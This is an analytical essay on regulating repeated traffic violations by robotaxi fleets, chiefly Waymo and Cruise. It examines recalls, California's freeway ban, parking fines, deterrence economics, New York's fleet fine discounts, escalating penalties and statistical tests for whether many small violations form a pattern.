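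The first known violation after the recall came one day later, but NHTSA didn't open the recall query until almost eleven months after that. The earlier evaluation remained open during that time, so officials were still studying the problem, but nothing limited where or when the cars could drive. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency will now also try to determine what caused the later incidents. If it decides that the remedy fell short, it can press for another recall.

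Recalls are also a poor match for most infractions, because the law requires a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A tendency to pass stopped school buses easily meets that standard, but a tendency to stop in loading zones probably doesn't.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars began driving into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and did so five more times on 19 April. They had driven past signs marking the ramps as closed. An internal safety committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars respond to closures.

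On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo then paused freeway rides in several cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles.

In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars sometimes drove into freeway construction zones because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or failing to recognise the zone.

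Waymo later resumed freeway rides, and the incursions returned at a similar pace. Its cars had at least 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet grew by about 16 percent between the two recalls, so the risk per car may have fallen slightly, but a fair comparison would also need to account for how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they encountered.

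On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways with immediate effect, saying they posed an "imminent hazard". The order applied to both of the company's permits, for deployment and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

The DMV's ban on Waymo using freeways took effect on 11 November, according to a DMV email of 17 November cited in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV did not tell the public until 17 November, six days later, and some early reports could be read as dating the ban to then. California's rules gave Waymo five days to request a hearing, so the announcement came just after that period ended, which may be a coincidence.

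The dates of the incidents behind the order are less certain. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 the next day. The officers were driving across the lanes to slow traffic, and one swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. But Rivers, using the recall documents, dates three construction-zone incidents to 9 November, and a video of the highway patrol encounter appeared on 10 November. If the later dates are right, the DMV acted within about two days of the Burlingame incident.

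Waymo announced on 17 November that it had also paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Two days later, the company filed its new recall, which included cars with the sixth-generation system that the June recall had left out. Regulators who tie a correction to one software version need to check whether the next version has the same fault.

Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before it can return to California's freeways. The DMV has not set a date for a decision. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

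The ban immediately stopped Waymo's cars from entering closed freeway lanes, but only by keeping them off freeways altogether. It will become clear whether Waymo has fixed the fault only after the cars return, as it did after the spring pause. The DMV would be wise to let them back on a few freeways first, so that if the fix fails, it can find out after a few incidents.

### The federal letter of July 2026

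Driverless cars had been obstructing emergency crews for years before a federal official made the problem a public priority. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in downtown Austin. A police officer climbed in and moved the car within two minutes, and local officials said the delay did not significantly affect their response. By then Austin had logged 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, including cars that ignored officers' directions or blocked traffic.

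In a letter to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He argued that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", so developers could not excuse these failures as bad luck.

In the letter, the agency called on developers to concentrate their resources on the problem immediately and promised to "schedule meetings" by the end of July to hear their solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* described a firmer deadline, reporting that companies had until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem. In either version, companies had no deadline for fixing the problem, and the letter included no measure of success.

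Axios thought Morrison was clearly aiming at Waymo, although the letter went to the whole industry. It also noted that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation, though it often does, and that it was unclear what punishment, if any, would follow. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but threatened developers only with NHTSA's existing enforcement powers.

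In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, this was persuasion with a rather faint reminder of what might follow. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, devotes much of its space to rules the agency is removing or relaxing for the same companies. An agency can drop a pointless rule about windscreen wipers and still be strict about ambulances, but a developer might conclude that a regulator so keen to help the industry grow would hesitate to restrict it.

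Waymo made some improvement in the autumn with an update and recall for junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand, but Claims Journal links that recall to a collision, not to the letter. The highway patrol encounter on Interstate 280 happened at about the same time, four months after Morrison had told developers that their cars must get out of the way. Meanwhile, California had required developers to answer emergency calls and clear an area, and had passed a law that will add fines in 2028. These measures are much easier to enforce than a general call to do better.

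### How the responses compare

| Problem | How fast officials responded | What the response reached | Milder steps first? | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise blocking streets | Fleet cut agreed one day after the fire engine collision; suspension 22 days after the pedestrian was hurt | The developer and its driverless fleet in California | A voluntary cut, then suspension | Few driverless cars remained to test it, then none |
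| Waymo passing school buses | Federal evaluation within two months of the first violation; recall after almost four | Tickets reached the owner, and the recall covered one software generation | Tickets, meetings and requests | Yes, after both the update and the recall |
| Waymo entering closed freeway lanes | State ban seven months after the first Phoenix incident | The developer's permits and all its driverless freeway trips in California | Waymo's own restrictions and a recall | Yes after the recall; the ban prevents a new test |
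| Cars obstructing emergency crews | Federal letter four months after the Austin ambulance incident | Every developer, but no particular fleet or software version | The letter was itself a mild step | Yes, in November |

Waymo fills most of the roles itself, so almost any penalty reached the right company. In Austin, its cars kept passing buses after the company was ticketed, even though it could change the software. Penalizing the right party matters, but violations can continue until engineers find a fix.

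The most effective responses limited where or how much the cars drove. These limits worked before anyone understood the fault, and they didn't depend on the developer's promise that an update would fix it. Officials also had the most trouble obtaining them. The DMV needed Cruise's agreement, Austin's school district asked repeatedly and was refused, and California could order the freeway ban only because its new regulations had taken effect.

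### Did the enforcement pyramid work?

The freeway case offers the best support for the pyramid. Waymo first tried restrictions of its own, then a software correction and a recall. When those failed, the DMV imposed a restriction that applied only to freeways, so the company could still carry passengers on city streets. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the department's statement that the latest incursion came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". A regulator following Ayres and Braithwaite would justify moving up a level in the same way. The department also told Waymo what it had to prove to return to freeways.

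Waymo took most of those earlier steps itself. The DMV seems mostly to have watched the company's corrections fail, rather than imposing increasingly severe measures of its own. This is a weaker version of the theory, but still a reasonable one, because letting a developer try its own remedy saves everyone time if the remedy works, provided that the regulator is ready to act if it doesn't.

Regulators may have been responding to publicity rather than to the continued violations. According to Maxwell, the video of the highway patrol encounter appeared the day before the freeway ban. The federal school bus investigation followed a video from Atlanta, and Morrison's letter followed several widely reported incidents. Officials may have tolerated these faults for months and acted only when people could watch them online.

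But the DMV waited six days to announce the ban, which would be odd if it were trying to look tough after an embarrassing video. If three cars had just driven into a construction zone where people were working, that also gave it a reason to act on 11 November. The Atlanta video embarrassed officials, but it also led Austin's school district to review its own recordings and find a pattern. Publicity can help a regulator detect violations as well as push it to respond, and the two effects can't be cleanly separated in these cases.

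Danger explains regulators' restrictions better than repetition does. The DMV halved Cruise's fleet after a passenger was injured and suspended its permits after a pedestrian was dragged along the street. It banned Waymo from freeways because the company's cars were entering areas where construction workers were present. Repetition alone did not bring a compulsory restriction in any of these cases. The Austin school bus case is the partial exception because the violations were both dangerous and frequent, but the officials who wanted a restriction there couldn't order one.

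Regulators can reasonably act faster when lives are at risk. But if they restrict fleets only when there is danger, a developer whose cars make harmless illegal turns has little reason to expect more than a notice, however often it happens. Parking violations have been far more common than any of the incidents described here, and cities have responded to them with fines.

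## Do fines change what a fleet does?

San Francisco gave Waymo's cars 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) describes the rise in tickets since 2024 as a byproduct of the company's growth. To check that explanation, the table compares the number of tickets with the size of the fleet.

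| Period | Tickets | Approximate fleet | Tickets per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 300 | 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 800 | 5 |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | 1,200 | 6 |

The 300-car figure, from heise's *Waymo*, covers San Francisco, while the later figures cover the whole Bay Area. The fleet roughly quadrupled, but tickets per car also tripled, so fleet growth explains only part of the rise in tickets.

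That doesn't prove the software got worse at parking, because each car has probably made more stops since Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. Tickets per ride would be a better measure than tickets per car. If half of Waymo's 1.5 million California rides in September 2026 were in San Francisco, about one ride in 1,200 led to a ticket at the 2026 rate. Without the same figure for 2024, nobody can tell from these numbers whether the cars now park better or worse.

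Officers wrote 15 percent of all the tickets at just three places. They wrote 577 at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, another 369 two blocks away at 150 Beach Street, and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street in the Financial District. A human driver who got a ticket at North Point Street every day would presumably start dropping people off somewhere else.

Austin has far fewer tickets but a similar pattern. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* reports $9,325 in fines since 2024, mostly for stopping in tow-away zones. The counts are a little unreliable, because Carscoops' categories add up to more than 83. Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026) also reports a city count of only 20 Waymo parking citations, for a period ending in May 2026.

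*Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) concludes that the software consistently misjudges where it may stop. That is plausible, but the software might also recognise the zone and stop there anyway because the alternatives are worse for the passenger. Engineers would have to fix the first problem by improving the car's maps or its reading of signs. They could fix the second by increasing the weight the software gives to avoiding illegal stops, and a fine might well persuade a company to do that.

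### When paying is cheaper than correcting

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* gave the standard account of how fines deter. He assumed that offenders compare what they gain from an offence with the penalty they expect, which depends on the size of the punishment and the chance of getting caught.

A company with a software fault faces expected fines of n × p × F a year, where n is the number of violations in that year, p is the chance that an officer tickets any one of them, and F is the fine. A company that cares only about money will fix the fault if the fix costs less than that.

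Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars stop illegally in San Francisco, but n × p is the number of tickets. Waymo received tickets at a rate of about 5,390 a year, which at $115 each comes to roughly $620,000. A correction that ended all the tickets would be worth making if it cost less than that per year.

A real correction would probably prevent fewer tickets. Suppose five engineers, costing $300,000 each, spend a year improving where the cars stop, and keeping the maps current then costs $200,000 a year. If their work prevents half the tickets, Waymo saves $310,000 a year in fines, or $110,000 after the cost of the maps. It would take almost 14 years to recover the $1.5 million spent on engineers, so paying the tickets is cheaper. If the fine were $460 instead of $115, the company would recover the money in about a year and a half.

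Safety researcher Phil Koopman told Electrek that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo". Under the assumption about rides above, tickets cost the company about ten cents a ride, even at the higher 2026 rate.

However, the same fine becomes a stronger incentive as a fleet grows. Maxwell reports that Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If its San Francisco tickets also increased fivefold, the correction in the example would save $1.55 million a year in fines and still need only five engineers.

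Becker's model also leaves out reasons to comply other than fines. Waymo needs state permits and the city's goodwill, and it says it is working to improve how its cars park. But it could end pick-ups and drop-offs at North Point Street, where the fines average about $43,000 a year. Either the stop is worth more to Waymo than the fines, or nobody with the power to move it has looked closely at how much the fines add up to.

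Waymo pays its San Francisco citations through the city's Fleet Program, which sends companies one monthly invoice for all their vehicles, making it easy to pay without looking closely. According to *Pay a Parking Ticket or Transit Citation*, the city may boot or tow a vehicle with five or more delinquent citations. A company that pays on time therefore avoids that penalty no matter how many citations it gets. The DC Department of Motor Vehicles goes further and exempts enrolled fleets from booting and towing except in no-parking zones.

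### Raising the chance of a fine

A city can raise the expected fine by catching more violations, without raising the fine. If officers ticket one illegal stop in 50, a $115 fine costs the company an average of $2.30 per stop. Becker pointed out that governments can save money on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. To make an offender pay for the full harm, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If officers ticket one stop in 50, a stop that delays a bus and costs its passengers $10 in time would need a $500 fine.

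The chance of a fine for a moving violation can be tiny. Austin police had issued only six such citations to driverless vehicles when Axios asked. Texas makes companies liable for tickets, but writing one can be too much trouble. An officer must swear an affidavit describing the violation and submit it to the municipal court, which must then work out whom to summon from the company.

Driverless cars could make detection much easier because they record where they stop. Suppose San Francisco required Waymo to hand over those records and charged it for every illegal stop. If officers currently catch one illegal stop in 50, a charge of $5 would cost Waymo about $1.3 million a year, twice what it pays now. The city would have to check that the records were complete, since the company would have a reason to leave stops out. Even so, charging a small fine for every illegal stop is easier to defend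 than occasionally charging $500.

### Is a parking ticket a price or a sanction?

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as money someone pays to do what is permitted, like a parking meter charge, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. He argued that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm an activity causes, and sanctions when they know what conduct they want but can't easily measure the harm.

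If a company blocks a bus stop whenever the ride is worth more than the expected fine, the fine works like a price, even though it is legally a sanction. That price is probably wrong, since nobody set it by measuring the delay to buses.

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested the effect of introducing a fine. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind with any child whose parent was late.

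For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, under $3 at the time, for arriving at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level, while the other four centres, which had no fine, saw no such increase. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate until the study ended.

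Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was rather mild.

This evidence comes from one experiment at ten daycare centres in one city, and the fine was very small. A fine of 200 shekels might have led every parent to arrive by four. The guilt explanation also applies poorly to a company, which has no relationship with a parking officer like the one parents have with a teacher. San Francisco also had no period without fines to use as a comparison.

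The second explanation fits companies better. A developer that gets a notice of noncompliance in California can't be sure what the DMV will do after the fiftieth one. If the only penalty were a $100 ticket, the developer could budget for it and stop worrying. That is a reason to add fines to the DMV's other powers, not replace them.

### New York's discount for delivery fleets

New York City has spent two decades fining companies that treat tickets as a routine expense. Delivery firms there get so many tickets that contesting even a small share could overwhelm the city's hearings. In 2004 the city began a pilot with ten companies, including Coca-Cola and FreshDirect, that together received about a tenth of its 10 million tickets a year (The New York Sun's *Get a $115 Fine, Pay Only $98*). The pilot became the Stipulated Fine Program, in which a company gives up its right to a hearing in exchange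 for reduced fines, set in advance for each type of violation.

New York City sets the discount based on how often companies outside the programme lose their hearings. According to the New York City Department of Finance's *Department of Finance Announces Changes to Stipulated Fine Program* (2022), judges had upheld 58 percent of double-parking tickets, so the city set the reduced fine at $65 instead of the full $115. Participants had been paying $35. Streetsblog NYC (2018) reported that in earlier years they had paid nothing for many types of ticket.

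The cost to the city is disputed. In *How Does the City Collect Parking Fines from Delivery Companies*, an analysis for the city's Independent Budget Office, Rosenberg estimated that the ten most heavily fined firms saved up to $20.4 million in the 2018 fiscal year. That figure is a maximum because the firms would have won some hearings, though nobody knows how many.

More recent figures support the city's claim that it loses little. New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025) puts participants' reduction at 22 percent, almost the same as other companies obtained on the tickets they contested. This comparison makes the programme look somewhat better for the city than it is, since other companies contest only some of their tickets and participants get the discount without contesting any. But participants also pay 99 percent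 of what they owe, against 88 percent for other fleets. Excluding speeding fines near schools, the city collects about 78 cents per dollar of fines from participants and about 77 cents from the others.

It is unclear whether the discount encourages illegal parking. Streetsblog NYC's *A 'Fine' Mess* (2024) reports that double parking made up 8.3 percent of participants' tickets in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 3.5 percent for fleets outside the programme. A trucking consultant told the site that firms outside the programme are more careful because they must prove at a hearing that they were making a quick delivery. But the gap is weak evidence that the discount encourages double parking, because the programme is for firms that make deliveries and service calls, which have more reason to double-park anyway.

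The city raised the reduced fines in December 2018, which offers a rough test of whether higher fines work. UPS received 254,868 tickets in the 2018 fiscal year and paid about $57 for each. FreightWaves' *New York City hit UPS with $23M in parking fines in 2019* (2020) gives 348,890 violations for 2019, at about $66 each. FedEx's tickets also rose, by 28 percent. The increase of about $9 per ticket was not enough to make UPS park legally. The higher fines could still have prevented some violations, because the companies may have delivered more parcels or officers may have written more tickets.

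In 2018, when he was Brooklyn borough president, Eric Adams said that the city "shouldn't have the Stipulated Fine Program at all". As mayor, he kept it, and in 2024 his administration proposed cutting the reduced fine for double parking from $80 to $65. The city now charges program participants the full fine for 21 types of violation, including blocking bike lanes and fire hydrants.

In 2026 the city extended the programme to old tickets. The New York City Department of Finance's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* lets a company with more than 500 outstanding violations settle them at the reduced rates once a year. Some commenters warned that this would increase double parking. The department replied that it wouldn't, because companies pay what they would have paid on average after a hearing.

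In Becker's model the department is right, at least if hearings are free. But a company that contests a ticket has to find the delivery record and pay someone to argue the case. The programme removes both this work and the uncertainty, so a violation costs the company less even if the city collects the same amount. A city that negotiated a similar deal with a driverless fleet would save on hearings but lose some deterrence.

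### Should fines rise with repetition?

The simplest economic argument is against raising fines for repeat violations. If the tenth illegal stop delays a bus as long as the first, it does the same harm and should carry the same fine. A steeper fine could even make things worse by leading cars to circle the block several times to avoid a 20-second stop.

That argument assumes the first fine was already high enough, and it often isn't. The legislature may have capped it, as New York State's has. *NYC Parking Summonses & Repeat Violators* (reports.jehiah.cz) gives a limit of $100 for stopping and standing violations and $50 for the rest, before surcharges, and describes a bill to raise fines for repeat violators. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 1998 that when penalties are too low to deter fully, escalation can help, because breaking the rule today also raises the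 penalty for the next violation.

Repeated tickets are also informative. One ticket at North Point Street may mean that a passenger was slow to get out, but after 50, the company must know about the problem and has either chosen not to fix it or tried and failed.

Winand Emons made an economic case for the opposite approach in 2003, arguing that if offenders have limited money, the law may deter them best by taking as much as possible for the first offence. This has little relevance to a company backed by Alphabet, and it would be absurd to impose a huge fine on anyone for a first parking violation.

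A more practical objection is that large fleets would reach the highest fine almost immediately. If the fine rose with every tenth ticket a company received, Waymo would reach the maximum within days, while a ten-car rival whose cars each broke the rules much more often might never reach it. If tickets were counted per car instead, few cars would ever reach the higher fines.

The city could instead base fines on how often the same fault recurs, such as the same violation at the same address. For example, the first ten tickets in a year could cost $115 each, the next ten $250, and the rest $500. At the average rate for North Point Street, about 374 tickets a year, Waymo would pay around $181,000 instead of $43,000. It would pay nothing extra for isolated mistakes elsewhere, and it could avoid the higher fines by moving one stop. The city would have to count all cars running the same software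 together, or companies could keep resetting the count by registering cars under different subsidiaries.

New York already has escalating fines for some violations that cameras on buses record. The fines start at $50 and increase with the number a vehicle's owner has received in 12 months. In New York City Department of Finance figures, the average fine for driving or stopping in a bus lane was about $128 for commercial vehicles and $69 for passenger cars, so many of the commercial vehicles must have been fined repeatedly. Escalating fines haven't stopped these repeat violations, although a flat $50 fine might have led to more.

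### Other ways to set the fine

A fine based on a company's revenue would be noticeable to a large company without ruining a small one. One commenter on New York's 2026 rule suggested adjusting parking fines for income, and the department deferred the idea. However, a company's revenue has little to do with how much harm its badly parked car does. A Waymo blocking a bus delays it as much as a plumber's van would. Officials would also have to decide whether to count Waymo's revenue in the city, its revenue everywhere or Alphabet's. Revenue-based fines are better suited to companies that ignore an order to correct a fault than to individual parking violations.

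The city could try to set fines that take away the company's gain from stopping illegally. If a stop saves $5 worth of a car's time and officers catch one stop in 50, the fine would have to be at least $250. This removes the incentive without being harsher than necessary, but only the company knows what it gains, and it would have a reason to understate the figure. Taking away the gain is also inadequate when one violation can do great harm, such as blocking a fire engine, for which California will fine developers from 2028.

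Californian drivers ticketed for a broken light can often have the ticket dismissed for a small fee once they show that they have fixed it. A city could similarly cancel most of the fines for a software fault once the developer corrected it. The developer would then avoid future fines and also recover most of the past ones. At North Point Street, after a year of tickets, moving the stop would save the developer another $43,000 on top of the future fines avoided.

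The city would need to be strict about proof, because Waymo's assurances about school buses in Austin turned out to be premature. The city could hold the money for three months and return it only if violations of the same kind fell by, say, 80 percent while officers visited the address as often as before. It should also keep part of each fine. Otherwise a company could break every rule once without paying anything.

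Of these approaches, the best for software seems to be cancelling fines when the developer proves it has fixed the fault, combined with raising them if the same fault continues. Both depend on what the developer does after learning of the problem, which is the part it can control.

### What if there is nowhere legal to stop?

In *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, Herger (2026) thinks that San Francisco is punishing Waymo for the city's own failure to manage its streets. Taxis must stop within 12 inches of the kerb and keep away from bus stops, hydrants, driveways and bike paths. Herger argues that, with nearly 500,000 vehicles registered in the city, it is almost impossible to find such a place near where the passenger wants to be. Private cars take up most of the kerb and sit unused 95 percent of the time.

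Waymo made a similar defence to The Washington Times (2025), saying that its cars choose the "safest option" and generally stop in restricted zones when the only alternative is a busy road or a place far from the destination. Being dropped two blocks away instead of at the door can matter a great deal to a passenger who uses a wheelchair or is carrying a sleeping child. A fine large enough to end every illegal stop would make some of these passengers' journeys worse.

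Herger goes too far in accusing the city of making "a fortune" from driverless fleets. San Francisco issued almost $119 million in parking fines in 2024, and Waymo's $620,000 a year is about half of one percent of that. Human taxi drivers also have to use the same crowded kerbs. Scarce space doesn't explain why the cars return to the same few addresses, since an operator that knows its cars get a ticket a day at one spot can ask passengers to walk around the corner. The shortage doesn't excuse Waymo's 13 unpaid meters in Austin either.

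Where many passengers need to stop and there is no legal space, the city could turn some parking spaces into loading zones and charge a small fee for each stop. Kucera (2026), in *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo*, objects that one of the world's most valuable companies shouldn't get free use of a street that residents pay for. The fee would meet that objection. It would also be a price in Cooter's sense, because the city would be charging for something it had decided to allow.

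The city fines Waymo about $115 a day at 85 North Point Street, and the cars keep stopping there. If there is room, the city could charge a dollar or two per stop instead. If buses need the space, it could raise the fine until Waymo stops elsewhere.

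## When do many small violations amount to a pattern?

The 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street are obviously a pattern, since one fleet did the same thing at one address. Most cases are less clear. A regulator has to keep count in order to escalate sanctions, and with a fleet it is hard to decide what to count.

### Points on a driver's licence

California counts human drivers' traffic violations in points. A speeding conviction adds one point, and more serious violations add two. Under *Section 12810.5* of the California Vehicle Code (2020), the state presumes that a driver is negligent after four points in 12 months, six in 24 months or eight in 36 months.

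The California DMV says it sends a warning letter before that, at two points, which is half the 12-month limit. Its *Negligent-Operator Treatment Evaluation System* (2020) sets out the later steps, which are a notice of intent to suspend the licence, a probation hearing, and suspension for drivers who violate their probation. These steps form a small enforcement pyramid, and the driver can foresee each one.

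Penalising people for accumulated violations seems to work. Scott Masten and Raymond Peck pooled 35 evaluations of programmes for problem drivers in *Problem Driver Remediation* (2004). Suspending or revoking licences cut later crashes by 17 percent and violations by 21 percent, while letters and hearings had smaller effects. José Castillo-Manzano and Mercedes Castro-Nuño (2012) reviewed national penalty-point systems for drivers. Crashes, injuries and deaths fell by 15 to 20 percent at first, but the improvement wore off in under 18 months. One likely reason is that drivers learned how rarely the police caught anyone.

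### Giving a fleet a licence

Suppose a fleet drives 60 million miles a year in California, a little under half of Waymo's recent pace there, and gets only one point per million miles. If the DMV treated it as one driver, the fleet would have four points after 24 days, enough to lose its licence. A person who got points at the same rate and drove 12,500 miles a year would get one every 80 years.

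The obvious correction is to adjust the limit for exposure, the amount of activity in which violations can happen. A fleet that drives 60 million miles a year covers the same distance as 4,800 people driving 12,500 miles each. If each person may collect up to four points a year, the fleet's limit becomes 4,800 × 4, or 19,200 points.

That is far too generous, because only an unusually bad driver reaches the four-point limit. If the average driver gets one point every five years, 4,800 average drivers would collect 960 points a year. A fleet could collect nearly 20 times as many and still keep its licence.

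The limit for human drivers has to be loose because four tickets in a year might be partly bad luck. Over 60 million miles, luck mostly averages out, so a regulator can act on a much smaller excess.

California law makes some allowance for how much a person drives. If a driver asks for a hearing, the DMV must consider the driver's mileage. Lorry drivers who attend a hearing may also get a higher limit of six points in 12 months. But according to the California DMV's *The Negligent Operator Treatment System (NOTS)*, a violation in a lorry counts for one and a half times the usual points. Four one-point violations in a lorry therefore still reach the limit, so someone who drives for a living gets little extra allowance for violations at work.

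### How surprising are 32 violations?

A regulator could instead estimate how many violations a fleet would normally have and check whether the actual number is too high to be explained by chance. Suppose officers normally report one illegal turn for every three million miles a well-run fleet drives. The regulator should then expect 20 reports over 60 million miles, but this year there are 32.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If λ is the expected number, the chance of exactly k events is:

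P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k multiplied by every positive whole number below it. With λ = 20, the chance of exactly 20 violations is about 9 percent. Adding up the chances of 32, 33, 34 and so on gives about 0.8 percent, so a fleet that averages 20 violations a year would have 32 or more about once in 124 years.

The same 60 percent excess means much less when the numbers are small.

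| Expected violations | Actual violations | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 13 percent |
| 20 | 32 | 0.8 percent |
| 80 | 128 | Less than one in a million |

A small fleet can therefore be much worse than it should be for a long time before anyone can prove it. In a large fleet, even a minor excess can be statistically significant. If a regulator expects 2,000 violations and finds 2,100, luck alone would produce a count that high only a little over 1 percent of the time, but the fleet is just 5 percent worse than expected and hardly deserves a sanction. A sensible rule would require an excess that is both unlikely to be luck and large enough to matter.

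A high count for one kind of violation is weaker evidence of a pattern if regulators checked many kinds. If the DMV tracked 50 kinds of violation and expected 20 of each, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one kind reached 32 by luck.

None of the possible sources for the expected number of violations is ideal. The fleet's own record from last year shows whether it is getting worse, but a fleet that has always had too many violations will look normal. Other fleets are a better comparison if they drive in similar places. Human drivers are the comparison most people care about, but nobody records most of the illegal turns they make.

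The test's biggest weakness is that it assumes violations are independent, when one software fault can produce several in an afternoon. Suppose illegal turns come in groups of four, each group with a single cause. The regulator should then expect five groups and has found eight. Eight or more would occur by chance 13 percent of the time, so the 32 turns are much weaker evidence of a problem than if each had happened separately. The regulator therefore needs to know whether violations share a cause before it can rely much on the test.

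### Is a blackout one violation or 1,593?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company post quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for a reply.

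Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. Waymo added that some of the stops were caused by ordinary congestion rather than dead traffic lights.

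These figures are easy to confuse. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport planning body, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

If each stop counted as one violation worth one point, a fleet treated as one driver would have lost its licence after the fourth stop. With a limit of 19,200 points, it could go through twelve such blackouts a year. The table compares four ways to count.

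| What the regulator counts | Total for the blackout | What the count is good for | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | At most 829 | Finding a car with a broken part | Treats copies of one program as separate offenders |
| Events | 1,593 stops, of which about 64 needed a retrieval | Measuring the disruption | Makes one fault look like hundreds of decisions |
| Causes | Probably one main cause | Deciding what the developer must correct | Ignores how much harm the fault did |
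| Software versions | One, if every car ran the same release | Checking whether an update worked | Starts again at zero with each release |

Counting vehicles is the least useful approach because the cars didn't get stuck independently. Stanford CIS points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if the company treats each car separately.

Causes are the best unit for deciding whether to escalate, because a developer can correct a cause. The 1,593 events from a single evening's overload don't show that the developer failed to correct a problem 1,593 times. But events still matter for judging how serious a cause is. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the commission. A fault that can delay an ambulance that long deserves a faster response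 than one that annoys a few drivers, even if each counts as one cause.

Counting causes instead of stops also reveals a second failure that evening. Dispatchers again had trouble reaching Waymo's emergency hotline. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025 they had called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. The two hotline failures are a better sign of a pattern than 1,593 stops in one night, because Waymo had known about the first for six months when the second happened.

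Grouping violations by cause usually means relying on the developer to explain the cause. The developer will want to attribute all the incidents before a correction to the same fault, so that they count as one, and any later incident to a different fault, so that it doesn't count as a repeat. A regulator can limit this by defining the cause in terms of what a bystander could see, such as "stopped in a travel lane and needed help". If the developer thinks two such incidents are unrelated, it can produce the data to prove it.

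### Should an update clear the record?

After the blackout, Waymo set up an alert for sudden increases in its cars' requests for help with dead traffic lights. It also built a way to notify its cars that a whole area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests.

On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck again. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 stalled in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, while others stopped in travel lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. The power was on this time, and the cars had to deal with crowds and traffic. Waymo may well have corrected the fault if it was defined as confusion at dead traffic lights, but not if it was defined as many cars stalling together when something unusual happens.

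There is a fair case for clearing the record after an update, because the old violations came from a program that is no longer running and a developer should benefit from fixing a fault. But clearing it on the day of release would be wrong, as Waymo's school bus update in Austin shows. Developers also update their software often. If the record of a fleet driving 60 million miles a year were cleared every month, the regulator in the earlier example would expect fewer than two illegal turns per version and could hardly ever prove that a version was bad.

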